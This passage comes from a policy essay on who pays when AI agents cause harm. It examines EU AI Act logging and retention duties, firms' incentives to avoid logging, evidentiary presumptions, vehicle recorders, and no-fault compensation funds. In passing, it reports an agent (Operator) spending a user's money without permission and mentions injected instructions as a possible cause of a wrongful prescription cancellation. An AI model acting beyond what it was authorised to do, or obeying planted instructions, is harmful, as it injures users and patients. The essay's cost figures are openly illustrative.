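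Some agents will be exempt even after those dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, and selling one copy before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor could release an agent without proper logging in November 2027 and keep selling it. Few vendors could rely on this for long because they update agents so often, but they could argue for years over which updates were significant.

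The same regulation did not change the date for Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists as applying from 2 August 2026. Mahale adds that since that day people have had a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions, such as a refusal of credit. For about sixteen months, vendors must investigate serious incidents and deployers must explain decisions, but the Act does not require anyone to keep the records they would need. A vendor could even argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, and that it therefore has nothing to investigate, because the article that defines high-risk systems has also been postponed.

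The missing detail is supposed to come from a standard. Companies do not have to follow it, but once the EU has officially listed it, those that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2026, the European standards bodies published a draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), and took comments until 20 August. The draft has rules on choosing which events to log, on storage and on privacy. Its headings for the events follow the three purposes in Article 12, and none of the headings concerns which component failed.

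Mahale found the Commission's 32-word instructions for this standard circular because they tell the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the contents of the logs open. Mahale also treats the draft's requirements as unknown to the public, although the German standards institute, DIN, sells the English text from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft relies on a companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which is listed for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first deadline. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers companies a non-binding guide to record-keeping.

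### Six months of logs and three years to sue

Suppose the logging duties did cover the pharmacy's agent, and it cancelled the prescription on 10 January 2028. The vendor and the pharmacy could delete their logs on 10 July 2028. The patient's three years to sue under the EU's product liability rules would run until at least January 2031.

The minimum retention period is therefore one-sixth of the shortest time a victim has to sue, and one-twentieth of the ten years for which the vendor must keep its technical documentation. In 2031 the patient could still find out how the vendor designed the agent, but the logs of what it did that day may have been deleted.

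The six months are a minimum, and a patient could argue that the purpose of an agent that can stop someone's medicine requires keeping logs longer. The vendor would reply that data protection law forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary, and the Act expressly makes its retention rule subject to that law. Both arguments are reasonable, so a cautious vendor might well keep the logs for only six months.

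### What a system-level log leaves out

A log can meet the Act's requirements and still not show whose component failed. Mahale examined the provisions behind the three purposes in Article 12 and found that they all concern the system as a whole, covering whether it presents a risk, how it performs and how it interacts with other systems. The vendor's technical documentation must explain how the components fit together, but it describes the general design and does not record what happened in a particular incident. The Act treats a chain of models and tools as one system with one provider, so it does not require anyone to identify which component failed.

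In the pharmacy example, the value of the log would depend on how much detail the vendor chose to record:

| What the log contains | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The cancellation and its time | That the agent, and no employee, cancelled the prescription |
| What the pharmacist saw and clicked | Whether a human had a real chance to stop it |
| The exact text the model received and returned | Whether planted text reached the model, and whether a date was already wrong when the model read it |

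A vendor could argue that the first row is enough to monitor the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for the second row, on the grounds that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The third row matters most for separating the developer's fault from the vendor's.

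Even that row does not allow an exact replay. Mahale proposes grading records by whether an investigator can put the agent's steps in order, re-run one step while holding the rest constant, or defend the result against a hostile expert. Most commercial monitoring tools let investigators order the steps, but to test what caused a failure, investigators need to be able to re-run one. When several companies supply the services an agent uses, each may hold only part of the record.

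### The 2019 proposal for "logging by design"

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposed a stronger rule before the Commission drafted the AI Act. It recommended "logging by design", under which producers would equip their products to record information typically essential for finding out whether one of the technology's risks caused an accident. The duty would depend on the size of the risk, the cost and feasibility of logging, whether the information could be obtained in other ways, and the effect on other people's rights, rather than on a list of uses.

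The group proposed that if the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have helped to prove. The defendant may then try to disprove it. If an operator such as the pharmacy had to pay because of this presumption, it could recover the money from a producer that had failed to build in logging.

EU lawmakers later split this package between two laws. The AI Act requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, and it contains no presumption. The new Product Liability Directive contains several presumptions, one of which can apply when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act's logging requirement has been postponed to December 2027, which also makes that presumption much less useful against AI vendors until then. After that date, a vendor can log properly and delete everything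 after six months without breaking any rule. The victim would then have to rely on a less certain presumption, which covers cases where proof is excessively difficult.

### What a firm gains by not logging

The consequence for missing logs matters because logging can be against a firm's interests. Suppose a vendor's agent causes ten harms a year that cost the victims €200,000 each, or €2 million in total, and good logs cost €100,000 a year. Every victim sues. With logs, 60% of the claims succeed because the logs show that the vendor's product was at fault. Without logs, the victims can prove little, and only 20% of the claims succeed.

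- **With logs,** the vendor pays 60% of €2 million plus €100,000, or €1.3 million.
- **Without logs,** it pays 20% of €2 million, or €0.4 million.

The vendor saves €0.9 million a year by not logging. If missing logs triggered a presumption against the vendor, and it could rebut that presumption in only one case out of ten, it would pay 90% of €2 million, or €1.8 million, without logs. Logging would then save it €0.5 million. A weaker presumption could also be enough. Because logging costs 5% of the total harm, the vendor will log once victims without logs win more than 65% of their cases.

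Fines can have the same effect if they are large and likely enough. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the logging duties. A €15 million fine would outweigh the €0.9 million saving if the vendor had more than a 6% chance each year of having to pay it. But for small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000, so it would still save money by not logging even if the regulator fined it every year.

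The effect of a presumption also depends on which vendors it covers. Suppose it applied only to vendors that broke the six-month minimum, and three of the ten victims asked for the logs in time. A vendor that deleted its logs on the first lawful day would pay €0.36 million to those three, €0.28 million to the other seven and €0.1 million for logging, or €0.74 million in all. Keeping the logs until every victim had sued would cost it €1.3 million, so in practice vendors would delete their logs as soon as the legal minimum expired.

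These figures are invented, and real firms have other reasons to keep logs, such as finding bugs and reassuring customers. Even the 90% presumption would not persuade a vendor to keep logs if its victims would win 95% of cases with them. Under the presumption, most of those victims would be compensated, but they would not learn what happened.

### When logging rewards care and when it shifts blame

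Logging benefits society mainly if it reduces accidents. Suppose the same vendor could buy a safeguard for €400,000 a year that prevents half the harms. This would save the victims €1 million, so society is better off if the vendor buys it. The table shows the vendor's total yearly cost for each choice.

| The vendor's choice | Missing logs favour the vendor | Missing logs trigger a presumption |
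|---|---|---|
| No logs, no safeguard | **€0.4 million** | €1.8 million |
| Safeguard only | €0.6 million | €1.3 million |
| Logs only | €1.3 million | €1.3 million |
| Logs and safeguard | €1.1 million | **€1.1 million** |

When missing logs favour the vendor, it buys neither logs nor the safeguard, and ten people are harmed each year. With the presumption, it buys both, and five are harmed. The presumption makes the safeguard worthwhile even for a vendor without logs, because each harm now costs it more. The logs then correct the amount the vendor pays, since without them a vendor at fault in 60% of cases would pay in 90% of them. Hu and colleagues make a related point about testing how an agent's components work together. Everyone benefits from such tests, but each company bears its own costs, so a rational company would invest nothing in them without a legal requirement.

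This result depends on a log that shows who could have prevented the harm. Suppose the vendor instead requires a pharmacist to approve each cancellation by pressing a button. The pharmacist sees 300 requests a day, has a few seconds for each and approves nearly all of them. The log now shows a human approval before every accident, and victims' claims against the vendor succeed in only 20% of cases. The vendor pays €0.4 million in damages and €0.1 million for the logs. The safeguard would now save the vendor only €0.2 million in damages, so the vendor no longer buys it. Ten people are still harmed every year, and the pharmacy pays damages to more of them.

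Shifting the cost to a deployer makes sense if the deployer can prevent the harm more cheaply, for instance by having someone phone the patient before stopping a critical medicine, but it achieves little if the deployer can only click through warnings that the vendor designed. The EU Product Liability Directive limits this shift, because a vendor whose product was defective owes the patient full compensation even if the pharmacy supervised the product badly. The vendor may still be able to shift the cost in negligence cases, in disputes with the pharmacy, and for losses that the directive does not cover.

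### American sanctions for lost evidence

In the United States, federal courts rely mostly on penalties for losing evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies when electronic information is lost because a party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order the measures necessary to cure that harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before presuming that it was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may do so, or deciding the case against that party.

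The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. In the pharmacy example, a vendor would face no sanction under this rule if it never recorded anything, or if it automatically deleted its logs after 30 days, before anyone had heard of the injury. Most victims would still be in the 20% situation from the calculation above, and the vendor would still save money by not logging.

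Some evidence suggests that harsher sanctions change what companies keep. Before 2015, some US federal courts allowed juries to draw a conclusion against a party that had lost evidence through negligence alone. The committee that rewrote the rule said litigants were spending too much effort and money preserving evidence to avoid severe sanctions. It relied partly on complaints from companies, which had an interest in a milder rule. Such sanctions were also rare. In a 2011 study, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found requests for them in about 0.15% of civil cases.

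Google's conduct in an antitrust case over its app store is a clearer example. By default, many of its employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours, even while the case was under way. In February 2023, with a decision on sanctions pending, Google began automatically preserving the chats of employees involved in lawsuits. The judge ruled against Google the next month and later told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to it. The threat of a sanction changed Google's practice only after it had been sued, so the case is weak evidence that such threats persuade companies to create records before anything goes wrong.

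### Data recorders in vehicles

Carmakers have more experience than AI companies with compulsory records. The EU has required an event data recorder in every new car since July 2024. It stores data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. EU law does not allow the data to identify the car or its owner, because lawmakers wanted it for accident research, not lawsuits.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that steer a car on motorways without the driver's help, requires a second kind of recorder, which logs when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. This record establishes whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system failed. It can therefore distinguish the driver's responsibility from the manufacturer's, but it can't show whether the manufacturer or one of its suppliers was at fault. An AI agent's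 log that contains only human approvals has the same limitation.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has a better rule on retention than the AI Act. Data on whether the driver or the automated system was in control must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The car's owner must also arrange for people with a claim to receive the data. A similar rule for agents would let companies delete nearly all their logs quickly while keeping the few that someone may need in court. It would work less well for agents because an error such as a wrongly cancelled prescription may not be noticed as quickly as a crash.

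The best-known evidence that recorders make people more careful comes from company vehicles. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared Dutch and Belgian fleets with and without recorders, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew that their employer could confront them with the data. An AI agent has no job to lose, so a log can make it safer only if a company reads the log, or fears that a court will, and changes the product. The study is therefore more direct evidence for logging the actions of pharmacists who approve an agent's decisions than for logging the agent itself.

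Recorders also do not guarantee that victims see the data. In the Autopilot lawsuit that ended in a verdict against Tesla in August 2025, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash. The claimants' expert recovered the data from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

### Privacy, cost and selective recording

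A complete log of the pharmacy's agent would contain the names, medicines and messages of thousands of patients who were never harmed. A thief could steal it, and an employer or insurer might want to see it. The conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy became public in May 2025, when an American judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

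Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to logs and delete most of them early, but companies can also use it as an excuse to delete evidence against themselves. The German rule for cars deals with both problems by extending storage only after an accident. A vendor could also encrypt its older logs and give the key to an independent organisation, which would release a session's logs only when someone reported an injury. This would not reduce storage costs, and patients would have to trust one more organisation.

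Cost is a stronger objection to logging harmless agents than dangerous ones. In the calculation, logging costs €10,000 per accident, which is little compared with €200,000 of harm. If the agent caused one such accident every ten years, the expected harm would be €20,000 a year, and logging would cost five times that. The expert group's proportionality test handles this better than the AI Act's list of purposes, because it would exempt an agent that sorts holiday photographs and include one that can delete a company's database. But a vendor could not be sure of its duties under the test until a court had ruled on them.

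The hardest problem is that a vendor can keep logs and still leave out whatever would hurt it. It might record every approval by a pharmacist but not the text its software sent to the model. A rule that requires only that a log exist would reward this. The expert group's presumption is more precise, because it applies to each fact that the missing information would have helped to prove. The court would treat the approvals as evidence about the pharmacist but presume that the missing text contained the error. The vendor could avoid the presumption only by recording the text as well, or by persuading the court that nobody could reasonably have expected it to.

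## Proposals to compensate without finding the cause

Even with better logs and stronger presumptions, the patient in the pharmacy example still has to sue someone and prove at least part of what went wrong. Under other proposals, the patient would receive compensation first, and the companies would argue about the cause afterwards or not at all.

Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares three policies. The first keeps tort liability but presumes a developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The second gives developers immunity from lawsuits in return for safety measures such as outside audits. The third is a no-fault fund that pays anyone who suffers a listed kind of harm. Only the fund could compensate victims regardless of what caused the failure.

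A fund could also pay victims despite their own mistakes. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a negligence claimant who was even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing.

### Immunity in return for safety measures

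The May 2025 version of California's SB 813, which Haykel examines, would let private organisations certify AI developers, giving those developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers who publish their systems' limitations and known failures from claims over errors that occur while a licensed professional is using the system. The professional would be responsible for the result.

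The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) takes a milder approach by having the court presume that a product is not defective if its developer has tested and audited it, reduced the foreseeable risks and disclosed them. This reverses the EU's presumptions, and the patient would have great difficulty rebutting it when the logs are gone.

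OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would not affect the pharmacy's patient. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker, updated on 3 August, does not list any of these three state bills as enacted. The RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

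Supporters of immunity argue that developers will disclose more about their systems if claimants cannot use the disclosures against them, and that this will prevent accidents. Haykel doubts that immunity would work yet. Certifiers need paying customers, so they may compete by being lenient. An audit can be out of date within weeks, and careless developers can decline to take part. Immunity would also prevent the patient from recovering money from one defendant without providing compensation from another source.

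Haykel suggests limiting the immunity to claims by customers, so that bystanders could still sue. That would protect the patient, but suppliers like Cursor already get most of that immunity from their standard contracts, so they would have little reason to accept audits in exchange for it.

### The American vaccine fund

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid people injured by vaccines since 1988. Its money comes from a levy of $0.75 on each dose (more for a vaccine against several diseases). PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion. The programme covers medical expenses, lost earnings and lawyers' fees. It also pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. In return, manufacturers are largely immune from lawsuits.

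The programme uses a table that lists injuries and the conditions each must meet, such as how soon after vaccination it began. If an injury meets its conditions, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves that something else more likely did. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove causation to the ordinary standard.

By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 claims and compensated about half of them (13,310), according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs it. It had paid about $5.6 billion. About 60% of the compensation came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Although speed is the system's main attraction, a decision takes two to three years on average.

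A second American programme, which covers products used in health emergencies, such as Covid-19 vaccines, shows how much the table matters. Its claimants do not have to prove fault either, but they generally need compelling medical evidence of causation. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 8,004 decisions by June, of which 149, less than 2%, found the claimant eligible. The comparison is rough, because the two programmes receive different claims and missing medical records explain some of the refusals. Still, a no-fault fund for agents could fail the pharmacy's patient if it required proof of which component went wrong.

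*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025), an academic paper, proposes a state-backed fund modeled on vaccine injury compensation. The fund would cover harm from AI that companies test in "regulatory sandboxes", where a regulator supervises them and temporarily exempts them from some rules. It would not cover an agent already on the market.

### Nuclear power's shared pool

American nuclear law deals with fewer and potentially much larger accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains, the money comes in layers:

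- The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance, which cost an average of about $1.5 million a year in 2025.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
- If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full sum. No accident has exhausted the first layer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

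Many other countries channel liability by law, so victims can claim only from the plant's operator. The American system achieves a similar result through insurance, since the operator's cover also pays for claims against suppliers, such as the reactor's designer. A victim does not have to work out whose part failed before an insurer will pay.

All ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, much as ISO's forms exclude generative AI, but a separate compulsory policy covers those accidents.

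### Who would be an agent's operator

A nuclear plant has a licence, an address and one obvious operator, but several companies are involved in an AI agent, and lawmakers would have to choose which to hold liable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this the "many hands problem".

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would hold "operators" of AI liable. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, examines that proposal. It covered two kinds of operator. The first is whoever controls a risk of the system's operation and benefits from that operation, such as the pharmacy. The second is whoever continuously provides the system's data and technical support, such as the vendor. They would have been jointly and severally liable.

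Bertolini objects that this still leaves the cause unknown. If operators are liable only for the risk they controlled, someone has to find out which risk caused the harm. Bertolini compares this to working out whether a man in a forest was killed by a gunshot, a wolf or a falling branch. That is closer to the pharmacy example than to the example of two hunters firing similar guns. If every operator were liable whichever risk caused the harm, each would insure against the whole loss, and customers would pay for the same cover several times.

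The study proposes making one company strictly liable, normally the last one to deal with the victim while using the AI to provide a product or service, which in the example is the pharmacy. The patient would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or which component failed. The pharmacy's only firm defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control. The pharmacy could then try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the agent.

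That second step is the weak one because the pharmacy's contract limits its recovery to €6,000, and it would lack the same logs as the patient. Bertolini replies that a business that pays many victims can combine its claims, sue once, and spread the remaining cost through insurance and prices. A national chain could do that, but not an independent pharmacy with one claim. The reform would work better if the pharmacy took over the patient's rights against the vendor, including the EU's presumptions, and the law stopped the vendor from using its liability cap.

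Strict liability for deployers would also not help the owner of a website overwhelmed by an agent whose deployer cannot be identified. Each EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles, as in hit-and-run accidents. A similar fund for damage caused by AI agents would need a way to distinguish it from damage caused by ordinary hackers.

### Bills that put the developer first

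American proposals tend to start at the other end of the chain, with frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that these developers use contracts to push liability onto companies that can do little to test or safeguard the developers' models. Its July template bill for state legislatures would make the developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A companion template, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability along the whole chain. Only the second bill could help the pharmacy's patient, who would still have to show a defect.

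US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would let a deployer that has to pay damages recover the developer's share from the developer. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which might remove the pharmacy's €6,000 limit. But PolicyRisk notes that claimants would still have to prove causation. The bill gained another sponsor in March 2026. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it.

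### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability does little for victims if the liable company cannot pay, so the Parliament's 2020 proposal required operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance. It limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious financial harm. Other operators would have escaped liability by proving that they had chosen, monitored and maintained the system carefully. But they would still have had to pay if an untraceable outsider had interfered with the system. That rule would have covered an injected instruction, which had a 25% chance of being the cause. The Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which was weaker.

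Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that doesn't bear its losses has less reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can more than make up for this if they charge riskier customers more, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect them, and refuse to cover the worst risks. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, thinks this is most promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for smaller product failures.

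Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few major AI developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns and uses. To match the size of the nuclear industry's pool, five developers would each have to promise $3 billion. Because the pool would cover only catastrophes, it would pay nothing to a patient with a €200,000 injury. Requiring every pharmacy to buy insurance would help that patient, but insurers might not sell it without a limit on their total losses if they fear that one model could fail everywhere at once.

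### A levy that follows risk

Suppose a fund covers prescriptions handled by agents, and its table of injuries includes harm caused by an agent wrongly stopping a medicine. The patient has to prove that the agent cancelled a valid prescription and that the injury is of a kind the medicine normally prevents. The fund then pays €200,000, regardless of whether the model, the vendor's software or an attacker was responsible.

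The levy could be charged to developers, deployers or vendors. Developers could pay according to how much text their models process, which they already measure, but writing a poem would then be charged at the same rate as cancelling a prescription. Charging by text processed would also miss open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. Deployers seem less suitable because they are numerous and many are small. The vendor seems the best choice because it selects the model, builds the safeguards and knows what the agent is for. A pharmacy that built its own agent would pay as its vendor.

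Suppose ten vendors each handle 10 million prescriptions a year. One is careless and causes 55 injuries, while the other nine cause five each. The fund pays €20 million for these 100 injuries. The careless vendor could prevent 20 of its injuries by spending €1 million on a safeguard.

| | Same levy for all | Levy based on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Careless vendor pays | €2 million | €11 million |
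| Each careful vendor pays | €2 million | €1 million |
| Careless vendor's levy falls, if it buys the safeguard, by | €0.4 million | €4 million |

If all vendors pay the same levy, the careful ones subsidise the careless one, which has no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would save victims €4 million. A levy based on injuries would give it that reason. The vaccine levy is a flat one, the same for plain tetanus vaccine as for rotavirus vaccine, although HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 work out at about 36 compensated claims per million doses for tetanus and 0.4 for rotavirus. A flat levy is tolerable for vaccines because regulators test and approve each one, but nobody does that for most agents.

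The fund needs to know whose agent caused each injury, but not which part of the agent failed. With enough claims, it could still find patterns that suggest a cause. If agents built on one model cause three times as many injuries as otherwise similar agents built on another, the model is a likely reason, although no single case would prove it. Small vendors are harder to rate. A careful vendor with a million prescriptions would expect one injury every two years, so a single injury in its first year would make it look twice as dangerous as it is. The fund would have to average over several years or charge small vendors a standard rate.

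### The case against a fund

The usual objection is that companies will take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible, and weakens the incentive to take care unless liability depends on how well a company checks its system. A levy based on injuries answers much of this, though only for injuries that victims report. Bertolini replies more radically that reputation and safety rules encourage care, and that there is no evidence product liability does. If so, replacing lawsuits with a fund would do little to reduce care. But Bertolini's evidence concerns ordinary products, whose makers usually lose customers when something goes wrong. Reputation may be a weaker incentive for a vendor that supplies an agent to a pharmacy, because the patients may never learn which vendor it was.

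A second difficulty is deciding which harms to cover. Vaccines cause a fairly short list of illnesses, whereas an agent might delete a company's bookings, buy the wrong flights or stop someone's medicine. Haykel adds that nobody has the loss data needed to set a levy. These objections are strong against a fund for all agents but weaker against a fund for a single use. Haykel suggests starting with something like unauthorised payments above a minimum amount made by financial agents, and requiring companies to report incidents to build up better data. Membership would have to be compulsory, because the safest companies would otherwise leave to avoid subsidising the rest.

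*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers private insurance more efficient than no-fault liability, and points out that people already insure themselves against car accidents and medical bills. Insurance would spare the patient a dispute about the cause. However, health insurance pays for treatment but seldom for lost income or pain. The patient would also pay premiums for a risk the vendor created, and the vendor would save nothing by reducing it.

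A fund can compensate victims and still hold a careless company responsible. Haykel's example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can compensate victims when the polluter does not pay and then seek the money from the polluter. A fund for agents could pay the patient €200,000 and then sue the vendor. It would handle hundreds of similar claims, so it could afford experts that one patient could not, and it could demand the logs within days of the first report.
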